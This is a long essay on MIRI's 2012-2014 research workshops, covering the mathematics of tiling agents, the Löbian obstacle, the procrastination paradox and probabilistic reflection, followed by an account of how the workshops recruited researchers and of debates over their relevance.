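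Logicians have studied the same limit more generally. The false statement has the form "there is an x such that for every y, F(x, y)", where x is an agent and F(x, y) means that y is not a proof that would make x wait. A theory that proves no false statements of this form is 2-consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that no computer can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Montalbán and Shavrukov had independently asked whether this remains true if the computer has an oracle that can tell whether any given program stops. Łełyk and Walsh consider the question for all levels of consistency and all degrees of complexity in the sequence's definition, and find that the answer also depends on how the sequence is represented. The computable case is the relevant one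 for a machine that has to build its successors.

The paradox doesn't depend on formal proof either. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the informal argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, and that Christiano's system of self-referential probabilities has almost the same problem. They also saw an advantage in the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory can't prove that its successor's conclusions are true, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. A solution to the obstacle must therefore avoid bringing back the paradox.

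A reader of the later post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that there was anything to solve. Each agent's proof relies on the next agent, but the chain has no last agent to press the button. In a finite universe, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent has no successor to rely on and presses the button. This is correct, but the tiling agents were meant to avoid countdowns. Impatience would also help. If pressing the button on day t is worth 2^−t, waiting at least halves the value, so a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is just as good. The paradox affects agents that do not mind delay and have an endless line of successors.

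### What the proof of consistency is good for

The participants gave up some of the trust and kept the rest. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a construction that Fallenstein and Christiano developed from Herreshoff's. It uses ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice:

**Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".**

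The condition works as it does in Herreshoff's theories. If ZFC is consistent, each theory proves that the next is consistent, but PA cannot prove this for all of them at once.

The proof that these theories are consistent starts by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number n then codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ has a false condition, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. The theory before it, Tₙ₋₁, is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", the one before that adds the consistency of Tₙ₋₁, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that every theory in this finite sequence is consistent. It therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". As with Herreshoff's theories, it follows by Gödel's second theorem that T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are consistent too, because an inconsistency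 in Tₙ₊₁ would contradict Tₙ's proof that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Each Tₙ is sound because the only axiom it adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent under a certain condition, and Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So unlike Herreshoff's theories, which prove that ZF is inconsistent, these theories do not prove that ZFC is inconsistent.

Proving that a theory is consistent is weaker than proving that it is sound. For example, PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but it proves a falsehood. For Π1 statements, though, consistency is enough. Suppose that Tₙ₊₁ proves that a dam never floods the valley in some computable model of the world, but that in this model it floods on day 5,000. Simulating the first 5,000 days then proves that the dam floods. Because Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, the simulation can be formalized in it, so Tₙ₊₁ would prove both that the dam floods and that it never does.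 A consistent theory that contains PA therefore proves no false Π1 statements. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ for Π1 statements.

This is enough for an agent whose goal is a Π1 statement, such as "for every time t, the world still exists at t", as long as the world is computable. Such an agent can approve a successor without knowing what the successor will do, and the chain of successors never ends. With the button, the argument fails at line 4 in these same theories, because the statement that some later agent presses the button is not Π1. If one of these agents does find a proof that justifies waiting, the button will get pressed, because the theory is sound.

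The restriction is also relevant to a later critique, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, which objects to the pessimistic assumption that a successor might act on a proof of any formula. An agent that knows what kind of statement its successor will act on needs to trust the successor only about statements of that kind.

The agents still lose a little mathematics at each step. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does, and also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot. But logicians often measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point on all the theories must have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the same ordinal as PA but had no time to check. The note also describes a version that does not depend on ZFC. This version uses the condition that n does not code a contradiction in T₀, and is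 consistent if every theory in the series PA, PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on is consistent.

Two of the other reports were about parametric polymorphism. Soares wrote up "Fallenstein's Monster", which combines it with the new sequence to cover goals that are not obviously Π1 statements. The construction is named for its grafted-together look, and Fallenstein hoped someone would find a prettier one. The other report disproved a conjecture that one version of parametric polymorphism would let an agent rewrite itself without losing any mathematical strength.

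### Definitions that never reach the bottom

All these sequences define each theory in terms of the next one, with no last theory to start from. A definition like this can fail to pick out a unique sequence. For example, the equations x₀ = x₁, x₁ = x₂ and so on hold whenever all the numbers are equal, whatever their value. Fallenstein expected theories to be similarly undetermined, but the mathematician Will Sawin correctly guessed otherwise. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents the proof that Sawin and Fallenstein found at the workshop. The proof shows that if a computer can list the equations, any two solutions are equivalent, meaning that corresponding theories prove the same sentences.

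The proof uses Löb's theorem. Let U₀, U₁, U₂, … and V₀, V₁, V₂, … be two solutions, and suppose that PA proves them equivalent. Each theory contains PA, so each proves that provability in Uᵢ is the same as provability in Vᵢ. The axioms of Uⱼ and Vⱼ differ only in which of the two kinds of provability they mention, so the two theories are equivalent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that the solutions are equivalent, then they are". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they are equivalent.

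There is a very short proof that the simplest descending sequence, in which each theory is PA plus the soundness schema for the next, is inconsistent. Theories that all contain the contradiction ⊥ prove everything, including each other's soundness schemas, so they solve the equations that define the sequence. Every other solution is equivalent to this one and therefore inconsistent. The same argument fails for Fallenstein's sequence. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would be PA plus the false claim that n codes a contradiction in ZFC. To show that inconsistent theories solve the equations, PA would have to refute that claim for every n at once, and so prove ZFC consistent.

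Löb's theorem also follows from the uniqueness result. If a theory T proves □φ → φ, where □ means provability in T, one can write an equation for T that includes this formula as an axiom. T plus φ solves the same equation, so T already proves φ. The post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* later tried a sequence of languages instead of theories, where each language has a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing the later truth predicates. This construction also implies the simple sequence of soundness schemas, so it fails for the same reason.

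### Weaver's notion of assertibility

Weaver, who gave a tutorial on the first day of the workshop, wanted to change what an agent needs before it acts. The report on tiling agents had shown that an agent that can show a proof exists may still be unable to use its conclusion. Sometimes the agent cannot produce the proof, because a proof can be astronomically long even when the argument that it exists is short.

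Allowing the machine to act on "A is provable" solves only some of these cases. Another rule would be to delete every mention of provability from a statement and act on what remains, but Weaver showed that this can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing the references to provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

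He proposed adding a symbol W for assertibility, so that Wφ means "φ is assertible". A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not a particular formal theory proves it. The axioms include φ → Wφ but not the reverse, Wφ → φ. They also allow W to pass through "and", "or" and "for every number n", so that if φ(n) is assertible for each n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible too. For statements that contain W, the logic does not assume that either the statement or its negation holds.

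These restrictions keep the liar paradox from making a contradiction assertible. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by the first axiom, but by definition it would also not be assertible, so L is false. In ordinary logic it would follow that L is assertible. The negation of L is also assertible, so a contradiction would be assertible too. Weaver's logic does not permit the step from "it is false that L is not assertible" to "L is assertible".

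A theory with this symbol can prove, as a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. One axiom states that the other axioms are assertible, φ → Wφ makes that axiom assertible too, and every rule of proof preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the theory cannot infer that what is assertible is true. Weaver also proved that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence, either alone or with any specific number of Ws in front.

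The remaining change is to the agent's rule. If A permits an action, so does WA. In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), an interview with Muehlhauser, Weaver imagined someone who may build a spaceship only after establishing that it won't blow up. Suppose the builder can show that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the ship is safe, and that if the hypothesis is false, the ship is provably safe. The hypothesis was unproved in 2014, so the builder knew that the ship was either safe or provably safe, but not which. Weaver's rule lets the builder go ahead, because "the ship is safe" and "the ship is provably safe" each imply W(the ship is safe). Similarly, "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0" is assertible, so an agent can act on it even though PA cannot prove it.

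Delegating actions is harder than using a finished result, because the first agent has to approve everything the second might do. Weaver noted that a machine could avoid the problem by letting its assistant prove theorems but not act, or by leaving some of its own code off limits. Otherwise, it could accept a weaker standard than its successor does. An agent that will act on a proof of "the goal is achieved" with nine Ws in front can build a successor that requires eight, because whatever the successor proves is assertible, which adds a W. That successor can build one that requires seven, and so on until no Ws are left.

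To continue forever, Weaver's agents start with an unspecified number of Ws, κ₁, and the theory states that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, but they cause no contradiction, for the same reason that PA has nonstandard models. All the agents reason in the same theory and differ only in how many Ws they need.

Weaver's guarantee against false conclusions covers any definite number of Ws but not κ₁, so it does not by itself prevent an endless line of agents from each activating the next without any of them achieving the goal. Weaver told Muehlhauser that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had since proved a precise version of his suspicion that only nonstandard solutions are possible. He preferred parametric polymorphism to the other existing approaches, but felt that the problem description still lacked something essential.

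### The thesis advisor's theorem

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013), Fallenstein's reply, examined the simpler rule that Weaver had started from, which does not use the notion of assertibility. Under this rule, an AI can act if it proves that the action is safe, or proves that this is provable, and so on. Suppose the AI finds a theorem prover that displays a lemma whenever it has established the lemma in the same extended sense. The AI can tell that some number of repetitions of "it is provable that" leads to the lemma, but not how many, so it can't use the lemma. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky first took this as a sign that the AI still did not trust a system that reasons as it does.

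Fallenstein then used a parable to argue that the AI might be right. A young mathematician is sure of a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does, has established it. The advisor learned it from an earlier advisor, and the chain goes back through an infinite past. Each has carefully checked that the previous one reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. This is the procrastination paradox in reverse, with each person relying on someone earlier instead of someone later.

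To prevent this, something has to decrease along the chain. In the first series of tiling agents it was the strength of the theory, and in Weaver's simple scheme it is the number of repetitions. If a prover displays the lemma with the number 1,584, the AI can use it, but another prover that relies on this display has to show at least 1,585. Following the numbers down therefore leads to a prover that actually proved the lemma. Every prover can use PA, so the scheme loses no mathematical strength.

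Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to answer that such a chain could exist only in an infinitely large world. Fallenstein agreed that the real world is probably finite, but standard mathematics can describe infinite worlds. If a theory allowed the infinite line of advisors to establish whatever they liked, one could turn the story into a proof of 0 = 1. The stories therefore help identify which forms of trust are inconsistent, even if the events in them never happen.

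### Rewards and unreliable construction

The restricted trust of December 2013 covers more goals than "the world still exists". Fallenstein and Soares applied it to agents that add up rewards over time. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so that the total is finite. An agent with a default plan B wants to know that plan A is at least as good. This compares two infinite sums and does not look like a Π1 statement, but they found an equivalent that is:

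**For all times T and T′, A's rewards up to T, plus the most that A could possibly earn after T, are at least B's rewards up to T′.**

If the rewards, their weights and the total of the weights are all computable fractions, a program can check this for any given T and T′. Suppose A is worse, with a total of 0.6 against 0.7 for B. Once T is so late that A could earn at most 0.04 more, the left side is at most 0.64. B's rewards up to a late enough T′ exceed 0.65, so the comparison correctly fails. An agent using Tₙ can therefore rely on a successor's proof in Tₙ₊₁ that one plan is at least as good as another.

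The proof that one agent may build another also needs some facts about the world. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, stated these for worlds described by a causal graph, a network in which each node's value depends on the nodes that point to it. An agent is a node that turns observations into actions, and it builds a successor by making a later node behave as a chosen program. It can justify doing so if it proves that:

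- the successor departs from its own default plan only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good;
- the successor's default plan is at least as good as the agent's own;
- the theory that the successor uses is sound, in the sense of the soundness schema;
- the action really does install the chosen program.

The last requirement is too strict for a world with cosmic rays and broken parts, so Soares weakened it. The agent may instead compare its own default plan with the average result of trying to build a successor, weighted by the chance of failure. Suppose the agent's default is worth 5, a successful successor's default is worth 6, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with 1. The attempt is justified if it succeeds at least 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build other robots, fits the conditions. The third requirement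 remains, however, so the report gives no new way around the Löbian obstacle. It shows that uncertainty about whether construction will succeed is easier to handle than uncertainty about the successor's reasoning.

By July 2015 researchers were grouping the open questions under the name Vingean reflection. The restricted theories had met the Vingean principle for some goals, but agents using them could act only on proofs. A realistic agent would have to trust a successor whose conclusions were probable rather than proven.

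### Trust based on expected utility

Armstrong had already observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, Löb's theorem makes Henkin's sentence provable, but probabilistic reflection allows its probabilistic counterpart, "my probability is above one half", to have a probability of 0. Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles.

Demski and colleagues took up this possibility in 2025. They preferred probabilities because tiling results might be much simpler without the obstacle of Löb's theorem. They also based trust on preferences instead of proof of soundness. An agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when it has the chance. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones in this sense, so they have no motive to remove the property.

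Their agents use Dai's updateless decision theory, judging a response by its average result over everything they might have observed. In Dai's 2010 version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a complete plan in advance, with a response to every possible observation. If the world is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects the result, such an agent has no reason to modify itself. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is another without it that produces the same outward behaviour and is worth the same. But this involves hardly any trust, because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation. It also violates the Vingean principle, since the agent works out its later actions beforehand.

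The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, so it has to trust its later decisions when it makes earlier ones. It can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. An agent with this problem would have good reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to rule out such cases.

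The simplest way is to assume that every part of a plan at least as good as the agent's own looks at least as good when judged separately. Tiling then follows quickly, but the assumption does nearly all the work, and the agent never has to reason about how it will decide. The main theorem uses more detailed assumptions. Imagine a robot that could use a soldering iron on Monday to fix its response to an alarm on Tuesday:

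- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response cannot itself be a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Soldering in a response is worth as much as pretending to solder and then giving the same response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The robot expects to do at least as well by leaving Tuesday's response to a calculation of the best pair of responses for the two days as it would by knowing that pair in advance.
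- **Action coordination.** The robot is certain that the best response on Tuesday, considered separately, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The robot is certain that it will choose the response with the highest expected utility on Tuesday, although it need not know which response that is.

**Under these assumptions, an agent using UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself.**

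The proof shows that, on Monday, some action that involves no modification is at least as good as soldering. By fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then giving the chosen response on Tuesday. This is worth no more than the best pair of responses for the two days in which Monday's involves no modification. By the faith assumption, the robot expects at least as much from leaving Tuesday's response to the calculation of the best pair. By action coordination, that calculation gives the same answer as choosing on Tuesday in the ordinary way, which the robot is already certain it will do.

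This formally satisfies the Vingean principle, because the robot trusts its decision rule without predicting what the rule will choose. But Demski and colleagues thought the faith assumption nearly broke the principle, because it requires the agent's estimate of a future choice to be as good as if it already knew the choice. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. The proof also depends on the agent's expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's self-referential probabilities could make sense of these, but no computer can calculate them. The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and colleagues expected to relax them considerably but not to remove them, since an agent that learns from experience never observes the full results of a permanent change to itself.

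The theorem also does not resolve the procrastination paradox, because it concerns only what the agent prefers given its own beliefs. An agent that is wrongly certain every day that it will press the button later has no reason to modify itself, so it would tile but never press the button. A proof-based agent with a sound theory is better protected, since it cannot be certain of a false conclusion.

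### Attempts with logical inductors

A logical inductor seems a natural replacement for the probabilities that no computer can calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that it comes to trust its own later prices. In the long run, it gives a sentence a probability of at least about 70% on the condition that the sentence's price will be above 70 cents at some later date. This result covers only beliefs, so it does not provide the trust in decisions that a tiling theorem needs.

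The combination is awkward because updateless decision theory relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything, since it has had little time to compute. It would be foolish to act on commitments it would have made then. Demski and colleagues used a variant of counterfactual mugging to show what the agent should do instead. In their version, Omega asks for $10 after heads and offers $100 after tails. The coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses.

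If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the coin's bias. It should pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay no matter what it saw, because the coin is fair on average. So an updateless agent should use new information exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, which would keep a terrible starting point from doing much harm.

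This requires the agent to have some equivalent of an observation. When it thinks for longer, its beliefs change without any new evidence from outside, so they proposed treating its complete list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence stating all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it currently assigns a probability, so it cannot assign one to such an observation. In unpublished work, Eisenstat modified the method to extend its beliefs to these very long sentences, so that changes in its beliefs become ordinary Bayesian updates again.

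The agent must also be able to judge what would follow from responding to one of these enormous observations in a certain way. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. By March 2025 the proposed additions included a rule that the expected values of two quantities must add up to the expected value of their sum. Soto suggested another rule, under which an agent that believes a general law should believe each case of it to the same degree, even if the case takes a very long sentence to state. Demski and colleagues conjectured that some version of these conditions would lead to tiling results that were more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

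## How the workshops worked and whom they recruited

Four people took part in the November 2012 workshop on Christiano's idea of probabilistic reflection. Yudkowsky recalled in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that they kept proving that versions of the idea either could not work or would not help an AI modify itself, until a promising one came a day after the workshop was due to end. The Singularity Institute's December newsletter gave the dates as 11 to 17 November, but MIRI's archive lists the 18th as the last day, which fits his account.

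Yudkowsky thought that the purpose of the work had kept the group going, and that without it the week would have produced another batch of impossibility results. The four carried on because they felt that a rational agent ought to be able to reason about itself somehow. Yudkowsky hoped the story would interest mathematicians in Friendly AI, but it is only one case. The July 2013 workshop had a similar purpose, but its main result was Sawin and Demski's impossibility theorem.

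### Three weeks or one

MIRI used the April workshop to find out quickly which problems were most tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute later. It gathered as many people and gave them as many open problems as it could. On the ninth day, when the newcomers were due to leave, about 50 people came to a party in San Francisco. Qiaochu Yuan of UC Berkeley explained the Löbian obstacle to supporters there, and other researchers explained their work at poster boards. MIRI reported in its newsletter that Daniel Dewey of Oxford had by then shortened the obstacle's name to "Löbstacle".

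Muehlhauser's review of the year named three problems on which the April workshop had made the most progress: probabilistic reflection, cooperation between programs, and parametric polymorphism. In each case a participant had arrived with an existing approach. Christiano's dated from November, LaVictoire had already designed Masquerade, and Fallenstein had an early form of parametric polymorphism. Yudkowsky also brought a draft of the tiling agents paper and rewrote much of it afterwards. The December results also drew on work that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done between workshops. The workshops seem to have been better for testing and improving ideas than for producing them from scratch.

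After April, MIRI switched to narrower, one-week workshops. All the 2013 workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems, and seven people, including Weaver and the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, came for the first day only. Tutorials could take up two days out of seven, compared with two out of 22 in April, which may partly explain why Muehlhauser found less progress per day in July.

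Muehlhauser wanted researchers to spend almost no time on administration. In the October 2013 strategy conversation that Open Philanthropy released, Yudkowsky said that Muehlhauser, deputy director Louie Helm and program manager Malo Bourgon organised the workshops. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems as fast as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

### Writing up at once

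MIRI was slow to publish the workshops' results. The tiling agents paper took about two months of researchers' time, and Sawin and Demski's proof took 17 months to appear. The archive page still lists an improved reflection principle from April 2013 as being written up.

In December the participants tried another method, setting aside time during the workshop and in the days just after it to write "quick and somewhat dirty" reports while the results were fresh (Fallenstein, *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, 2013). MIRI had released all seven reports by 31 December, 11 days after the workshop ended.

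The reports suffered from the haste. Hahn warned a reader that the hurried note on scientific induction might not be understandable. Another reader pointed out that a dash in one of its formulas looked like a minus sign. Someone else noticed that Yudkowsky's proof of the procrastination paradox relied on an unstated assumption that arithmetic can define the sequence of theories, and Fallenstein agreed. The omission does not matter for an AI, which could use only a sequence that a computer can list, but a reader new to the subject might not know that.

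On the other hand, these objections arrived while the authors still remembered the arguments. Demski, who had not attended in December, defended his prior against Hahn's criticism almost immediately. Trading polish for speed is reasonable for a private research group, but it was less suitable for the outside researchers who already found MIRI's work hard to follow.

MIRI tried dividing the work of describing open problems. Yudkowsky posted his thoughts on a problem to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger worked with several others to turn them into clearer posts on LessWrong. The first of these appeared in December 2013.

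### Who came

The 35 participants in the 2013 workshops were mostly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and independent researchers. By MIRI's count, 15 had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three were women, and three held a university post as assistant professor or above. Almost all were under 30 and had published little.

Five participants worked at Google: Bárász, Herreshoff, Slepnev, Wojtek Moczydlowski and Nate Soares. Philosophers who work on probability also attended, including Easwaran in September, Campbell-Moore in November, and Gregory Wheeler of LMU Munich in November and December. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop in Oxford, which made it easier to include Europeans.

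Another group came from online discussions. Dai, Drescher and Armstrong had attended a decision theory workshop that the institute held in March 2010. The workshop led to a mailing list, where they and others, including Slepnev, did much of the later work on updateless decision theory, mostly without being employed by the institute. Dai, Drescher and Slepnev continued that discussion in Berkeley in September 2013.

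MIRI also opened an application form to strangers in June 2013 and had received 227 serious applications by the end of the year. It had assessed 180 of them and considered 60 promising. Of those 60, 23 attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI, so the form brought in perhaps a dozen people the institute was unlikely to have found otherwise.

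According to MIRI's archived participant lists, 14 of the 35 people who attended in 2013 came to more than one workshop that year. Yudkowsky attended all five, Fallenstein four, Christiano three, and 11 others two each. Everyone at the November 2012 and May 2014 workshops also attended in 2013, so including those two workshops raises the number of repeat participants only to 15. The other 20 came once.

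When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, the median answer was 8.5 out of 10, so dislike probably does not explain why most did not return. Topics changed from one workshop to the next, and MIRI chose whom to invite.

Muehlhauser concluded that the workshops needed more experienced people, who would know related results, good research tactics and how to get a paper through peer review. He had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Someone who already knew that literature could have saved the others time.

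### Gowers and Baez

The first senior mathematicians to notice the work found it online. Timothy Gowers was one of several professional mathematicians who commented on the draft on probabilistic truth within hours of its release, but he is not listed as a participant in any of the seven workshops.

John Baez posted about the draft on the social network Google+, where people reshared the post 26 times, then wrote a longer article on his blog. In December he came to Berkeley for the workshop and wrote two more posts about it. Fallenstein advised readers to read one of them before the technical reports. Early in 2014 MIRI interviewed Baez about research tactics, according to MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014).

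The interest of Gowers and Baez impressed people who were already following MIRI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement wrote that it made them much more confident that the institute could produce solid mathematics and so attract better mathematicians, though they still thought its overall chance of success was pretty low. Another admitted they had never expected MIRI to produce anything of scientific note.

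MIRI also gave academics more notice. It had publicly named April's participants less than four weeks before the workshop began, but MIRI (2013) announced the December workshop on 24 July, nearly five months ahead, with Nate Ackerman of Harvard among those already confirmed. In October Yudkowsky spoke at MIT about tiling agents and cooperation between programs, and Christiano spoke at Harvard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson publicised both talks in his blog post *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago* (2013), where a commenter added references to the draft papers behind them.

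### The course list and the walkthroughs

Few people had the right mixture of training, so MIRI told potential recruits what to study. Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness* lists university courses and textbooks in subjects such as set theory, mathematical logic, computability, functional programming and cognitive science. Helm had at first assumed that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but came to see it as mostly a mathematical one. He invited anyone who already knew most of the material to get in touch, adding that such people rarely did. In the comments, Muehlhauser said that MIRI was not looking for great programmers at this stage, because the main work was to turn vague problems into mathematical ones and then solve them.

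One reader noted that the list had no game theory, social choice or mechanism design, though an AI would have to deal with other agents and combine people's preferences. This criticism soon looked well founded, since the April workshop's work on cooperation was about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory problem. Another wanted to replace some of the computer science with cryptography, to show students how far people had got with proofs of security after thousands of years of combined effort. A third thought researchers should learn from psychologists and neuroscientists what human values are and how the brain represents them.

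MIRI put a version of the list on its website in March 2013. By the end of the year the page had had more visitors than either the institute's "About" page or its donations page, but only about a dozen people had written to MIRI about it. Soares, a Google engineer who read the list, studied several of the textbooks and learned enough mathematics to attend the December workshop. Muehlhauser believed Soares could not have attended otherwise.

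Soares studied in public, and readers corrected his mistakes. His *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the paper from its preliminaries onward in a much plainer style. One reader pointed out that he had written the reflection principle's first condition as a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b instead of a < P(φ) < b. If a and b both equal P(φ), the version with ≤ requires the system to be certain that a number is both above and below a, which is impossible. Another reader asked whether a probability distribution over models makes sense when a language has too many models to form a set.

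These exchanges helped Soares learn and showed MIRI that he could explain its work, a scarce skill. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016) still names technical writing as one of the institute's main bottlenecks.

### From participant to researcher

On 13 March 2014 MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Fallenstein and Soares. It said that Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed to several new results, and that Soares had shown at the December workshop that he could help in several ways, including writing. MIRI also hired Bensinger and the researcher Katja Grace part-time, for exposition and forecasting. It told anyone else who wanted to join the team to apply for a workshop.

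Soares took over from Muehlhauser as executive director on 1 June 2015, less than 18 months after attending his first workshop. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* (2015), he named expanding the research team as one of his main priorities. He also announced that Jessica Taylor, who had come to the April 2013 workshop from Stanford, would start full-time in August.

For some of the others, the only dates come from the affiliations in MIRI's archive. These dates are approximate, because the archive still lists Soares at Google in May 2014, two months after MIRI announced it had hired him.

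| Researcher | First MIRI workshop in this archive | Number attended by May 2014 | Joined the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein | April 2013 | 5 | Announced March 2014 |
| Soares | December 2013 | 2 | Announced March 2014 |
| LaVictoire | April 2013 | 3 | By May 2015 |
| Taylor | April 2013 | 1 | August 2015 |
| Critch | April 2013 | 2 | By August 2016 |
| Garrabrant | May 2015 | 0 | By August 2016 |
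| Herreshoff | November 2012 | 4 | Announced March 2017 |
| Eisenstat | May 2015 | 0 | Announced March 2017 |
| Demski | July 2013 | 1 | By November 2017 |

Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were recruited later. Eisenstat had already organised a local meeting in February 2015, where four people read work by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski. They spent most of the meeting on a paper by Christiano, according to Eisenstat's *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015). MIRI hired both Eisenstat and Herreshoff from Google (MIRI 2017).

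### How good a hiring test?

Seven of the 34 people who joined Yudkowsky at the 2013 workshops had become MIRI researchers by the end of 2017. That is a lot of recruits for five short meetings, especially as MIRI had only one full-time researcher at the end of 2013. People who attended more than one workshop that year were somewhat more likely to join. Four of those 13 later worked for MIRI, compared with three of the 21 who attended once. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and MIRI was naturally more likely to reinvite people it already liked.

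It is harder to say how much the workshops revealed about candidates. MIRI already knew some of the best ones. Herreshoff had worked with the institute occasionally since 2007, and had spent part of the summer of 2009 working on the Löbian obstacle with Yudkowsky. Fallenstein became a research associate in December 2012, four months before attending a workshop. Taylor started work more than two years after the April workshop, and Demski joined more than three years after July's, so by then MIRI had plenty of other evidence about both. There is also no way to know how the applicants MIRI turned away would have done.

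Soares is the clearest case of someone a workshop helped MIRI discover, and the December change in method probably contributed. From a week of discussion, MIRI could tell who had ideas and could find mistakes, but not who would finish a paper. In December, participants had to write up their results during the workshop, so MIRI could see that too. Fallenstein and Soares wrote four of the seven December reports between them, and MIRI announced their appointments less than three months later.

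MIRI continued to value workshop attendance for its own sake. In June 2015 Soares, answering questions online as So8res, listed the number of people who had attended a workshop among the institute's internal measures of success, along with papers, research associates and the size of the research team.

Not every good researcher who attended the workshops wanted to work at MIRI. Leike and Campbell-Moore, who both came to Oxford in November 2013, pursued related questions at universities. Dai remained independent. By November 2017, Critch had returned to UC Berkeley and Taylor had left to work independently. Christiano had supplied the idea behind the first workshop and attended five of the seven, as many as Fallenstein, but did not join the staff. By November 2017 he was at OpenAI with his own research programme, and MIRI held a weekend workshop to explore what that programme had in common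 with MIRI's.

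## The dispute over relevance to real AI, 2013 to 2014

Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, took part in the April 2013 workshop but doubted that its mathematics had much to do with any AI system people would build. He explained why in the comments on Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013), where Christiano and Fallenstein answered him. He also discussed MIRI's strategy with its leaders in October 2013 and January 2014.

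Muehlhauser argued in his post that theoretical discoveries often come much later than they could. Philosophers did not seriously discuss how to act when unsure which moral theory is right until 1989, although they had all the necessary ideas in Jeremy Bentham's time. I. J. Good suggested in 1959 that an intelligent machine could design still better machines, but no professional philosopher analysed the idea until 2010. Probabilistic reflection appeared in 2013 but built on ideas from the 1940s. Muehlhauser guessed that progress is easiest where it brings no immediate profit, where few good researchers have tried, where new tools have appeared, or where only people with unusual views would value the result. Most of MIRI's problems fitted this description. Decision theory was an exception because many able people had worked on it, yet the September workshop had still found plenty of easy progress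 to make.

Steinhardt, by contrast, found that someone had already explored almost every promising idea he had. Few people in robotics knew all three of the techniques he combined in one paper, yet somebody else had published a fairly similar one. He thought MIRI found new results easily because it asked questions nobody else was asking. Modal agents such as FairBot belonged to a kind of decision theory MIRI had invented, so new theorems about them were no surprise. As a schoolboy he had amused himself in the same way, by inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties.

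Christiano agreed that modal agents were a toy problem on which people should expect fast progress, and that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the reflection theorem. He said his own work was plausibly, but not obviously, a significant contribution.

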